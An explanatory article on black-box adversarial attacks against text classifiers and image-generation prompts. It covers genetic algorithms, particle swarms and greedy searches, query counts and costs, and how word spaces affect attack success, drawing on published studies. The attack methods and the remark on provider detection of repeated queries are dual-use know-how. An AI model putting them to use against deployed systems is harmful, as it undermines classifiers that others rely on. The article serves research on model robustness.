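# Genetic algorithms for finding adversarial words and prompts without gradients, and how a smaller word space saves queries

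## Word-based adversarial inputs and the cost of a query

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), cites spam filters in 2004 as an early case and dates the modern research to 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks. Most of the early work concerned images, but models that read text have the same weakness. A tester can swap words in a text until the target model, the one being tested, gives a wrong answer.

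A genetic algorithm can find adversarial text when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. It creates new candidates by recombining and changing the words of earlier ones. Each candidate requires at least one query, meaning one input sent to the target model or to a generator that feeds it. Removing unpromising words from the search should reduce the number of queries, but it is less clear by how much and what the search loses as a result.

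In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the network labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The search changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The network then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although readers would still see it as a complaint. Sometimes changing one word is enough. In *TextAttack*, a paper on an open-source library for such tests, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a sentiment classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive at 99% and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative at 100%. Both changes count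 as valid, and the new labels as mistakes, only if people would still give the changed text its original label.

### Why words are harder to optimise than pixels

A pixel's brightness is a number, so a tester can raise it from 120 to 121 without a viewer noticing. If the tester also knows the model's gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, they can adjust thousands of pixels at once in the most damaging direction.

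This approach doesn't work directly on words. No word is a small step away from "terrible", so any change means substituting another whole word, which the reader can see. Alzantot and colleagues make both points. They also consider representing each word as a vector (a list of numbers that places words of similar use near each other) and following the gradient there, but a point between two word vectors usually doesn't correspond to a word. Replacing every word with the nearest one also ignores syntax, so the sentence looks odd. Gradient methods for text do exist, but they need a way to get from vectors back to words. A tester without gradients has to try words and see how the model responds.

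### Editing a text and composing a prompt

In the film review example, the search edits an existing text that has a correct label, and it may replace the text's words with near-synonyms. The word space is the set of words the search may put in each position, which here means the original word and its permitted substitutes.

A search can also compose a text from scratch. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for image-generator prompts to find the natural conditions under which an image classifier fails. The template names a fixed animal and has seven open slots, for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. Each slot has its own word list; the one for weather has eight words, from "sunny" to "humid". The generator makes pictures from the finished prompt, and the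 classifier labels them. If the prompt names a cat and the classifier gives any other label, the search has found an error.

Here the words don't have to be synonyms. "Foggy" and "sunny" describe quite different pictures, but either is legitimate as long as the picture still shows a cat. The results also depend more on chance, since the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

### What the tester can see

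NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients. Black-box attacks don't use this knowledge, and NIST divides them by what a query returns. Score-based access returns the model's confidence in its answer, while hard-label access, which NIST calls decision-based, returns only the answer.

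Suppose a swap lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 78% to 65%. A score-based search keeps the swap because the confidence fell, but a hard-label search receives "negative" both times and gets almost no information. Many hard-label methods therefore replace words at random until the label flips, then restore original words or find closer synonyms for as long as the label stays flipped. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that this wastes queries and degrades the text. Their method starts from the original text and looks for the small group of words that keeps the label from changing.

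Alzantot and colleagues assumed score-based access, but most commercial systems return no confidence scores, according to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The picture task partly avoids this problem. The classifier returns only a label for each picture, but a prompt can produce several pictures, and if the classifier mislabels three out of eight, the prompt scores 3/8. This gives the search a graded signal, but it takes eight pictures to score the prompt.

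### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack on a text model into four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation produces candidate changes, the constraints rule out unacceptable ones, and the search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, uses the same scheme and treats each attack as a constrained search problem. The scheme was designed for editing existing text, but it also fits prompt composition fairly well.

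| Part | Film reviews (Alzantot and colleagues) | Animal pictures (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Flip the label between positive and negative | Make the classifier name something other than the requested animal |
| Transformation | Replace a word with a near neighbour among word vectors adjusted for synonyms | Replace a word with another from the same slot's list |
| Constraints | Change at most 20% of the words; new words must be close in meaning and fit the context | Keep the template and the animal fixed |
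| Search method | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm that also deletes words from the lists |

Zhu and colleagues also want each picture to resemble its animal. This doesn't fit neatly in the table because it is more a preference than a constraint. They measure the resemblance with CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with captions, and add the resulting number to the prompt's score. A poor likeness therefore counts against a prompt without disqualifying it.

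The division into parts is useful mainly for interpreting results. A new search method often comes with new constraints, and either could be the cause of a higher success rate. Looser constraints admit more candidates, some of which will fool the model whatever search method is used. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain in *Searching for a Search Method* that much of the literature is impossible to compare for this reason.

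### How many texts there are to search

Yoo and colleagues also give the size of the problem. Take a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes. Every position can hold the original word or one of its substitutes, which makes T + 1 choices, and the choices in different positions multiply. Subtracting the one combination that leaves the text unchanged gives

(T + 1)^W − 1

possible altered texts. "Perfect performance by the actor" has five words, so with three substitutes for each there are 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 variants. A tester could try them all. Excluding "by" and "the", as Alzantot and colleagues exclude common articles and prepositions, leaves three words and only 63 variants.

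Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the text gets longer. Twenty words, still with three substitutes each, give about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take some 35 years to test at a thousand queries a second. Removing one substitute per word reduces the count to about 3.5 billion, roughly 315 times fewer. But a practical search tests only a small fraction of either space, so there is no reason to expect it to need 315 times fewer queries.

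The number of prompts a template can produce is the product of its list lengths, since there is no original to subtract. If all seven lists in the animal template held eight words, as the weather list does, the template would produce 8^7, or about 2.1 million, prompts for each animal.

### Success rates and query budgets

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which in the editing task is the number of texts on which the search fools the model divided by the number of texts it attacked. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so that the model's ordinary errors would not inflate the rate. They counted an attack as a failure if the search ran out of generations or needed to change too many words.

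Zhu and colleagues measure the success rate per image, as the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong. This rate includes ordinary errors, which can be frequent. Plain prompts with no adversarial wording already gave a rate of 29.2% for dogs on one classifier, against 0.0% for sheep. A per-image success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain prompts.

Even within the editing task, success rates can differ widely between papers. Guo and colleagues report a 93.6% success rate for a hard-label method called LeapAttack, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6%. Both tested it against BERT, a 2018 language model that remains a standard test subject, on the same collection of short film reviews and with 100 queries per text. The share of words changed may explain the gap, since it was 17.0% in the first experiment and 5.0% in the second, and an attack succeeds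 more often when it is allowed to change more words. In the second comparison, PivotAttack skips candidates that alter too much of the text, and the low success rates for every method suggest that a similar limit applied to all of them.

The number of queries matters just as much. A query budget is the largest number of queries a search may use, normally per text. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, a well-known score-based method, against BERT on those film reviews with three budgets. It succeeded on 13.7% of texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its query budget.

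Researchers set query budgets according to the length of the text and the purpose of the test. Guo and colleagues allow between 50 and 150 queries for reviews averaging 20 words, and between 400 and 1,000 for reviews averaging 215. They based these limits on the average number of queries TextFooler needs. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses a budget of 200 queries per text when training a model and 2,000 when evaluating it.

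Papers also differ in what they count as a query. Guo and colleagues count every query toward the budget, including those for the random replacements at the start that produce the first flip. Morris and colleagues store each answer so that they don't have to send the same text to the model twice, and this alone makes their version of the Alzantot algorithm five times faster. A genetic algorithm that often generates the same candidates again will have a much lower query count if repeats are excluded.

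### Why queries are scarce

NIST calls reducing queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks, and says that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. For short texts sent to a commercial language model, saving money is a fairly weak reason to reduce them. The first of several rates on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list is $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and a hundredth of that for GPT-6 Luna. At those rates, a thousand queries with a 300-token review and a five-token answer would cost about $3.25 on Astra and about three cents on Luna. Attacking 500 reviews, the number Guo and colleagues draw from each collection, would cost roughly $1,600 on Astra or $16 on Luna if every search used a thousand queries. The expense could limit a thorough comparison on Astra but would be negligible on Luna.

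Zhu and colleagues put the price of an image from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, at $0.12. At that price, a search that needs a thousand images costs $120 for a single animal, and one image for each of the 2.1 million prompts in the example above would cost about $250,000.

Providers may also limit the number of queries directly. Zhu and colleagues mention that DALL·E 3 does this, but they give no figure. Guo and colleagues add that a long run of nearly identical inputs may attract the provider's attention, which is a concern more for real attackers than for researchers.

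Queries also take time, even when the tester owns the model and pays no fees. The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor for each film review it succeeded on. That is tolerable for a few hundred reviews, but adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to a model's training data, may need one for every text in the set. At that speed, one pass over the 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take more than twelve days. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries to represent running time, which is reasonable when each query takes about the same time. It is less reliable for comparing different tasks, because a call to an image generator and a call to a small text classifier both count as one query, however long each takes.

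## How a genetic algorithm searches over words

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and replaces it with a new population each round, called a generation. It scores every candidate with a fitness function and favours high scorers as parents. It then combines parts of two parents to make each new candidate, or child (crossover), and alters some or all of the children (mutation).

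### Editing a review

In the method of Alzantot and colleagues, a routine called Perturb makes every word change. It picks one position in the text at random, weighted by the number of near-synonyms each word has, so a word with six is twice as likely to be picked as a word with three. It then chooses the replacement in three steps.

1. It looks up the eight nearest words in GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words tend to occur together, and discards any that lie too far away. Ordinary GloVe vectors place "good" close to "bad", because the two occur in similar sentences, so the method uses a version adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.
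2. A language model ranks the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and the routine keeps the best four.
3. The routine sends the target model one version of the text for each of the four, and keeps the version with the highest probability for the label the tester wants.

Only the last step queries the target model, since the word vectors and the language model belong to the tester. Suppose Perturb picks "terrible" in a negative review that the target model gives a 22% probability of being positive. If the four remaining substitutes change that probability to 23%, 24%, 26% and 29%, Perturb inserts the word that gave 29%.

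The search begins by running Perturb 60 times on the original review, which gives 60 candidates with one changed word each. A candidate's fitness is the probability the target model assigns to the wanted label. If the model gives the fittest candidate that label, the search ends. Otherwise, the search copies this candidate unchanged into the next generation (elitism) and fills the other 59 places with children.

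For each child, the search draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness. At each position in the text, it takes the word from either parent with equal probability. It then applies Perturb to the result, so every child receives a new word change as well as a mix of its parents' changes. The search stops if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations.

On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy baseline that repeatedly applies Perturb to one text succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words.

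They also attacked a model trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The search could edit only the second sentence. In one pair, the first sentence described a runner striving for the finish line and the second said that a runner wants to head for it. Changing the second "runner" to "racer" moved the model from "entailment" at 86% to "contradiction" at 43%, the highest probability of the three labels. The search succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs. The edited sentences averaged nine words, so the 25% limit on changed words allowed about two changes. The greedy baseline never succeeded under this limit.

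The gap between 97% and 52% is large, but the genetic search could use far more queries than the baseline. The authors cut reviews to 100 words, so the baseline could change at most 20 of them. At four queries per change, that is 80 queries, while a full genetic search could use thousands. A fairer baseline would restart the greedy procedure from the original text until it had used as many queries as the genetic search. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

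### What a full search costs

The starting population needs 60 × 4 = 240 queries. Each generation then needs 60 to score the population and 59 × 4 = 236 for the new word changes, or 296 in all. A search that fails after 20 generations has therefore used

240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160

queries. Perturb has already scored most of these texts when it chose their last word, so a program that remembers those scores can avoid the 60 repeats and finish with 4,960. Yoo and colleagues express the same growth as g · p · T, for g generations, p candidates and T substitutes per word. The length of the text doesn't appear in this formula, because Perturb tries substitutes at only one position at a time.

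Longer texts still take more queries in practice. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT with substitutes from the same kind of word vectors, the genetic search averaged 78 queries per success on SNLI, 516 on short film reviews and 5,098 on longer Yelp reviews. A long text probably needs more changes, and so more generations, before its label flips. The SNLI average is only slightly above the 60 queries needed to test each starting candidate once, which suggests that many of those searches ended before crossover could contribute much.

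Implementations of this algorithm differ. OpenAttack, a code library for attacks on text models, has a default population of 20 and leaves a text unchanged if no substitute raises its score. TextAttack has a default population of 60 and, when no substitute helps at one position, tries another, which uses extra queries. It also checks each child against the constraints after crossover. The original code didn't, according to Yoo and colleagues, so it could accept texts that violated the stated constraints. In their version, if a child fails the check, the search retries crossover up to 20 times, and if every retry fails, it copies one of the parents at random. Two experiments described as using the algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues may therefore differ in their query counts and in the texts they accept.

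### Composing an image prompt

Zhu and colleagues use the same components to write prompts for an image generator. Their template contains the animal's name, the seven slots, and fixed instructions that the animal must face forward and occupy the main part of the scene. These instructions should rule out pictures that fool the classifier only because the animal is tiny or turned away. GPT-4 can write the word lists for a new subject, using the animal lists as an example.

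The search starts from 20 prompts filled with random words. The fitness of a prompt p is

F(p) = ASR(p) + λ · SEM(p).

ASR is the prompt's success rate and SEM is the likeness score from CLIP. CLIP turns each picture and a caption such as "a photo of a cat" into vectors, and SEM is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The weight λ is 0.1, so the likeness term can add at most 0.1 to the score, while one more mislabelled picture out of the eight per prompt adds 0.125. Likeness should therefore mostly decide between prompts with equal success rates, although volunteers rated the pictures as much better likenesses when the search included the term.

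The search again selects parents with probability proportional to their fitness, and each child takes the word for each slot from one parent or the other. Each word then has a 1% chance of mutating to another word from the same slot's list. Unlike Perturb, mutation uses no queries to choose a good word. With 20 prompts of seven words each, an average of 1.4 words change per generation, so the search depends mostly on the words in its starting prompts. These prompts cover most of a list of eight words, since each word has a 7% chance of being absent from all 20.

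After mutation, another draw decides which children survive. It is a roulette draw, in which each child's chance of being picked is proportional to its fitness. This favours the fittest children but doesn't guarantee their survival, although the authors describe it as selecting the fittest individuals. If the search draws 20 survivors from 20 children and may draw the same one twice, about seven children will drop out even when all are equally fit. The search also deletes words from the lists as it runs, and it stops after eight generations or when the success rate reaches a set threshold.

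The procedure as Zhu and colleagues describe it has no elitism, so the best prompt so far can be lost, either because crossover mixes it with another or because the wheel doesn't select it. This matters less than it would for a film review, because the result is the whole final batch of prompts and not a single text. Elitism could also hurt here, because pictures vary from one request to the next and the best score in a generation is therefore partly luck. A search that keeps a lucky prompt without retesting it will go on breeding from it.

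### One generation by hand

In an invented example, prompts that describe a cat have three slots, each with a list of five words, so there are 5^3 = 125 possible prompts. The generator makes five pictures for each prompt, and fitness is the share of those pictures that the classifier mislabels, with no likeness term.

| Prompt | Colour | Gesture | Weather | Fitness | Parent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
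| A | white | sitting | sunny | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | black | running | rainy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | green | sleeping | foggy | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | brown | stretching | humid | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The fitness values add up to 2.0, and dividing each by this total gives the parent probabilities. The average fitness of the population is 0.5, and the expected fitness of a parent drawn with these probabilities is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.6. Selection therefore favours better prompts fairly mildly.

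Suppose the draw picks C and D. The child gets the colour "green" and the weather "foggy" from C, and the gesture "stretching" from D. Mutation then changes "foggy" to "snowy", a word that was in none of the four prompts. Crossover could not have produced "snowy", because it only rearranges words already in the population. The finished child describes a green cat stretching on a snowy day.

The generator makes five pictures from the child prompt, and the classifier might mislabel two. The child's fitness would then be 0.4, which is lower than either parent's, though it could equally have been 1.0.

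If each picture counts as one query, scoring the four starting prompts takes 20 queries, and scoring the four children in each generation takes another 20. Drawing parents, crossover and mutation need no queries. Eight generations would bring the total to 180 queries, compared with 625 for testing all 125 prompts. If mutation worked like Perturb and tried four words for each child, every generation would need 80 queries for mutation alone, which may be why Zhu and colleagues change words without testing them first.

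The example also shows how easily the best prompt can be lost. If the same prompt can serve as both parents, a child copies D exactly when D is drawn twice (probability 0.16) or when D is drawn with another prompt and supplies all three words (probability 0.06). The chance that none of the four children copies D is then 0.78^4, or about 37%, even before mutation and the survival draw. But D's high score may be partly luck. A prompt that fools the classifier 60% of the time in the long run will score 0.8 or more on five pictures about a third of the time.

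Selection favours better prompts less strongly as a search progresses and the scores become similar. If the four scores were 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, the parent probabilities would all lie between 24% and 26%, and the draw would be almost random. One remedy is to make the probability proportional to e^(F/T), where F is the fitness and T is a setting called the temperature. ArtInt's *Population-Based Methods*, part of an online AI textbook, explains that the temperature determines how strongly the draw favours fitter candidates. TextAttack uses a temperature of 0.3, which would raise D's probability from 40% to 52% in the earlier example. With the four nearly equal scores, that temperature would make little difference, and a lower one would be needed.

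### What crossover adds

Crossover can combine useful changes from different candidates. One version of a film review might replace "terrible" with "horrific", and another might replace "kids" with "youngsters". If each change somewhat lowers the model's confidence in its answer, a text with both should lower it further. A child of these two versions has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes. Without crossover, a descendant of the first version would get the second change only if Perturb happened to pick "kids" and choose the same substitute.

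In principle, crossover also speeds up the search. Candidates in the starting population have one changed word. With mutation alone they gain at most one more per generation, so five changes take at least four generations. With crossover, a child can at best have three changes after one generation (one from each parent and one new) and seven after two. On average, though, a child inherits half of each parent's changes, so crossover makes the children more varied without increasing their average number of changes. One child in four inherits neither of two useful changes, and selection has to pick out the children that did inherit them.

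Crossover works well when each word has much the same effect whatever the other words are, but fails when words depend on each other. Suppose a white cat is hard to recognise in fog and a black cat is hard to recognise at night. A prompt with "white" and "foggy" and one with "black" and "dark" would both score highly, but half of their possible children would describe a black cat in fog or a white cat in the dark, both of which may be easy to recognise. Similarly, two word substitutions that are each acceptable alone can make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning when combined.

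The form of crossover affects how often a pair of words stays together. Choosing every word separately splits a pair half the time. Single-point crossover picks one place in the text and swaps everything after it. A 20-word text has 19 places to cut, so two adjacent words stay together 18 times out of 19. Single-point crossover almost always separates words at opposite ends of the text. For this reason, ArtInt says its effectiveness depends on the order of the variables. A sentence has a natural order in which neighbouring words often belong together. The order of slots in a template is more arbitrary, and a designer could put colour next to weather if they seemed likely to interact.

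Another approach is to have a trained model generate the child. *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines crossover as generation conditioned on the parents, and tests it on routing problems, adversarial prompts for language models and molecule design. A model that has learned which words go together could in principle avoid some of the bad combinations produced by mixing the parents' words at random.

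Crossover may also be unnecessary when words interact very little. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformer models such as BERT may be close to submodular, meaning that each substitution tends to add less than it would have earlier. If so, a search that takes the best available substitution at each step should already do well, leaving less for crossover to improve. Crossover would then be most useful for problems between the two extremes, where single changes give too little guidance but groups of words still work when moved into another text.

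The experiments so far don't show how much crossover contributes. The comparison in Alzantot and colleagues changes the population, parent selection, crossover and number of attempts all at once. Zhu and colleagues test their search without the likeness term and without word deletion, but don't report a test without crossover.

### Selecting on several objectives

A single fitness score doesn't settle how to balance the attack's success against the quality of the text. Alzantot and colleagues handle quality with constraints, and Zhu and colleagues use a weighted sum. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization Guided* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) uses three separate scores: how far the classifier's probability has moved, what share of the words match the original in the same position, and how similar the two texts are in meaning according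 to a neural network that encodes sentences as vectors.

Of two candidates, the method selects the one that dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on all three scores. If neither dominates, the method selects the one with fewer other candidates close to it in score, which keeps the population varied. It applies this selection, known as NSGA-II, to parents and children together, so a good parent can survive without a separate rule for elitism.

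The search uses a population of 64, single-point crossover and up to 60 generations. The authors try two mutation methods. One replaces words with their neighbours in the adjusted word vectors, much like Perturb. The other uses a neural network trained to reproduce its input, whose less likely outputs tend to differ from the original by a word or two.

| Method | Average success, SST | Average success, IMDB |
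|---|---|---|
| Word swaps from vectors | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Word swaps from the neural network | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Neural network, with typing errors in half the population | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.9% | 18.1% |

These are averages over three classifiers on IMDB and on SST, a collection of short film review sentences. DeepWordBug is an earlier attack that introduces spelling errors. The neural network does better than the word vectors on both collections, but the highest success rates also depend on typing errors, which enlarge the set of permitted texts. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain over DeepWordBug comes from selecting on several objectives.

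The success rates on IMDB are also far below the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different classifiers and limits, so they aren't directly comparable, but the selection rule may explain part of the gap. The original review has perfect scores for matching words and for meaning, so no altered text can dominate it, and the population can fill up with texts that have hardly changed. A smaller problem is that the score for the classifier's probability, as written, counts movement in either direction. A change that raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label can score as high as one that lowers it.

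### GAversary

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) describes GAversary, the most recent variant, which chooses replacement words based on the surrounding text. It stores each candidate as a list of changes instead of a complete text. If the original is "green grapes are very tasty", the candidate "green apples are highly tasty" is stored as two entries, one for position 2 and one for position 4. This saves memory and simplifies crossover. A child inherits each of its parents' entries with a probability of one half, and if both parents changed the same position, it takes one of the two words.

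To mutate a candidate, GAversary hides a random word and estimates a word vector for the gap from up to four words on either side. It then finds the words nearest to that vector and keeps the one that moves the target model's prediction furthest in the wanted direction. Because GAversary starts from the context, whereas Alzantot and colleagues look for words close to the old word before checking the context, its replacement isn't guaranteed to be a synonym. GAversary mutates each starting candidate five times instead of once.

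Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with two existing attacks. BAE uses BERT to propose replacements. A2T comes from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* and aims to produce training examples with little computation. The targets were three classifiers of short film reviews: BERT and two older neural networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM.

| Target model | Original accuracy | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary | Queries, A2T / BAE / GAversary |
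|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 16 / 59 / 92 |
| WordLSTM | 77.9% | 38.6% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 14 / 57 / 89 |
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 18 / 63 / 133 |

GAversary fooled BERT on about 77% of the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly, compared with 57% for BAE and 29% for A2T. GAversary was less successful on AG-News, a collection of news articles in four categories. There it lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, a success rate of about 23%, and averaged 218 queries.

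It also altered the texts more, changing 20% to 21% of the words in the film reviews, while the other attacks changed 11% to 14%. It doesn't require a replacement to match the original word's part of speech or meaning, and some of its replacements are poor. In one review, which used the phrase "figures from the real-life story to portray themselves", it changed "figures" to "numerals" and "portray" to "describes". In another, it changed "the" to "per", even though it is supposed to leave such common words unchanged. The looser limits could account for a good part of its advantage, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the search method.

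The number of queries needed is also uncertain. The text of the paper gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement in trials after 20 generations, but its table of settings lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. Even with the smaller population, five mutations for each of 20 candidates should take at least 100 queries before the first crossover. The reported averages for WordCNN and WordLSTM are lower than that, which may be because many of the mutations found no substitute to test or because the count leaves out repeated texts.

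On a subset of the reviews, GAversary sent more queries against WordCNN than BAE or A2T but ran faster, taking 66 seconds compared with 666 for BAE and 117 for A2T. BAE runs BERT to propose words, which takes much longer than querying a small classifier. When the target was BERT, GAversary took 1,547 seconds, slightly more than BAE's 1,484 and almost four times as long as A2T.

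## Controlled comparisons of word spaces and search methods

The test of GAversary changed the word space as well as the search method, and Yoo and colleagues found the same problem in earlier comparisons. TextFooler's developers compared it with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, but TextFooler filters its texts with a neural network that compares the meanings of whole sentences, while the genetic algorithm uses a language model to check how well a new word fits. Another team claimed that its method, based on random sampling, beat the genetic algorithm, but the team ran it with no check that the text kept its meaning.

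To separate the effect of the word space from that of the search method, a tester can run several search methods in one word space, then repeat the test in others. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) did this with three word spaces and three search methods in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Yoo and colleagues also used three word spaces, but they tested more search methods and counted the queries.

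### Three fixed word spaces

A fixed word space stays the same throughout a search. Both studies take their substitutes from three sources, including WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and lists their synonyms, and the adjusted GloVe vectors that Alzantot and colleagues used.

The third is HowNet, which labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Zang and colleagues allow one word to replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. They replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, each with a word of the same part of speech.

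The three sources can give very different lists. For "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped", the word vectors gave six substitutes, including "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker". WordNet gave none, and HowNet gave 63, including "cheese", "ham", "pizza" and "chocolate". Few of these are synonyms of "pie", but replacing it with "ham" is harmless when the task is to judge the sentiment of a review. The same swap is riskier in SNLI, because a sentence about someone eating a pie doesn't imply that they are eating ham.

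On the short SST sentences, HowNet gave an average of 10.97 substitutes per word, compared with 3.27 for the word vectors and 3.08 for WordNet. The word vectors gave few substitutes partly because the method of Alzantot and colleagues keeps at most four words after ranking them with a language model. In a sentence with five replaceable words, these averages would give about 1,400 possible texts with the word vectors and 246,000 with HowNet.

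Yoo and colleagues use the same three sources but add stricter filters. The changed text must score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For WordNet, they measure this with a network that encodes whole sentences. For the other two sources, they use BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using vectors from BERT. With the GloVe vectors, each new word must also have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the word it replaces. Comparing two of their word spaces therefore tests the source of the words and the filters together, but search methods compared within one space all use the same source and filters.

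### Rival search methods and their query growth

Greedy search tries every substitute at every position and keeps the single change that lowers the model's confidence most. It then repeats this on the changed text. Beam search works the same way but keeps the best b texts at each step, where b is the beam width. This helps when the best pair of changes doesn't include the best single change.

Word importance ranking avoids rescanning the whole text after every change. It first measures how much each word matters, for example by masking it (replacing it with a placeholder) or deleting it and recording how far the model's confidence falls. It then goes through the words once, from most to least important, replacing each with the substitute that lowers the confidence most. PWWS, a version that needs more queries, also tests every substitute before ranking the words. It scores each word by multiplying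 the effect of masking it by the largest drop in confidence that any of its substitutes produces.

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of texts, as a genetic algorithm does, and calls each one a particle. The search stores the best text each particle has reached and the best text any particle has reached. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best text and then from the overall best. In the version of Zang and colleagues, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, and the probability of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The texts therefore stay varied early on and converge later. Each particle may also mutate, with probability

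max(0, 1 − 2m),

where m is the share of words that differ from the original. A text with a quarter of its words changed mutates half the time, and a text with half of them changed no longer mutates at all.

The chance of copying a word depends on a number called the velocity, which the search updates for each position. The paper's formula lowers this chance where the particle's word differs from the word in the best text, although copying only has an effect at those positions. The sign in the formula is probably a misprint.

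Yoo and colleagues show how the number of queries grows for each method. In the table below, W is the number of words, T the number of substitutes per word, p the population size and g the number of generations. The last column applies the methods to an invented text with ten replaceable words and three substitutes for each, assuming a search may change each word only once.

| Search method | Growth in queries | Queries in the example |
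|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking (masking or deletion) | W · T | 19 for three changes |
| Greedy | W² · T | 81 for three changes |
| Beam, width 8 | b · W² · T | up to 438 for three changes |
| Genetic algorithm, population 60 | g · p · T | about 180 per generation |
| Particle swarm, population 60 | g · p · W · T | up to 1,800 per generation |

Ranking takes ten queries to order the words and then three for each change. Greedy search takes 30 queries for the first change, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. The particle swarm needs many queries because the version that Yoo and colleagues tested scores every possible one-word change to each particle before it picks one.

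If the text doubles in length, ranking needs about twice as many queries and greedy search about four times as many. The genetic algorithm needs the same number of queries per generation.

### Three word spaces crossed with three searches

Zang and colleagues attacked BERT and an older network, a BiLSTM, on 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three collections. They used the genetic algorithm, PWWS and their particle swarm. These are the success rates against BERT:

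| Word space | Search method | IMDB | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | PWWS | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Word vectors | Genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| Word vectors | Particle swarm | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic algorithm | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | PWWS | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
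| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The table leaves out the genetic algorithm with HowNet. The paper reports the same six success rates for that combination as for the particle swarm with word vectors, but different measurements of text quality, so one set of success rates is probably a copying error.

The word space and the search method both affect success, and which matters more seems to depend on the length of the text. On SNLI, where sentences average eight words, changing from word vectors to HowNet raised the particle swarm's success by 25.8 points, while changing from PWWS to the particle swarm within the word vectors raised it by 10.7. On IMDB, where reviews average 234 words, the same two changes added 5.1 and 31.1 points. A short sentence has few positions to change, so a search has few options unless each position has many substitutes. HowNet's small gain on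 IMDB is less clear evidence, because the particle swarm was already close to 100% with word vectors. With PWWS, HowNet added 18 points even on IMDB.

An attack's success depends on more than the number of substitutes. WordNet and the word vectors gave about the same number per word, but the genetic algorithm's success rate on SST was 12 points higher with WordNet. Some of the WordNet substitutes were odd. In one film review, PWWS changed "biggest" to "great" and "lack of tension" to "want of tension". Odd substitutes like these may confuse a classifier more often than close synonyms do, in which case the higher success rate comes with lower quality.

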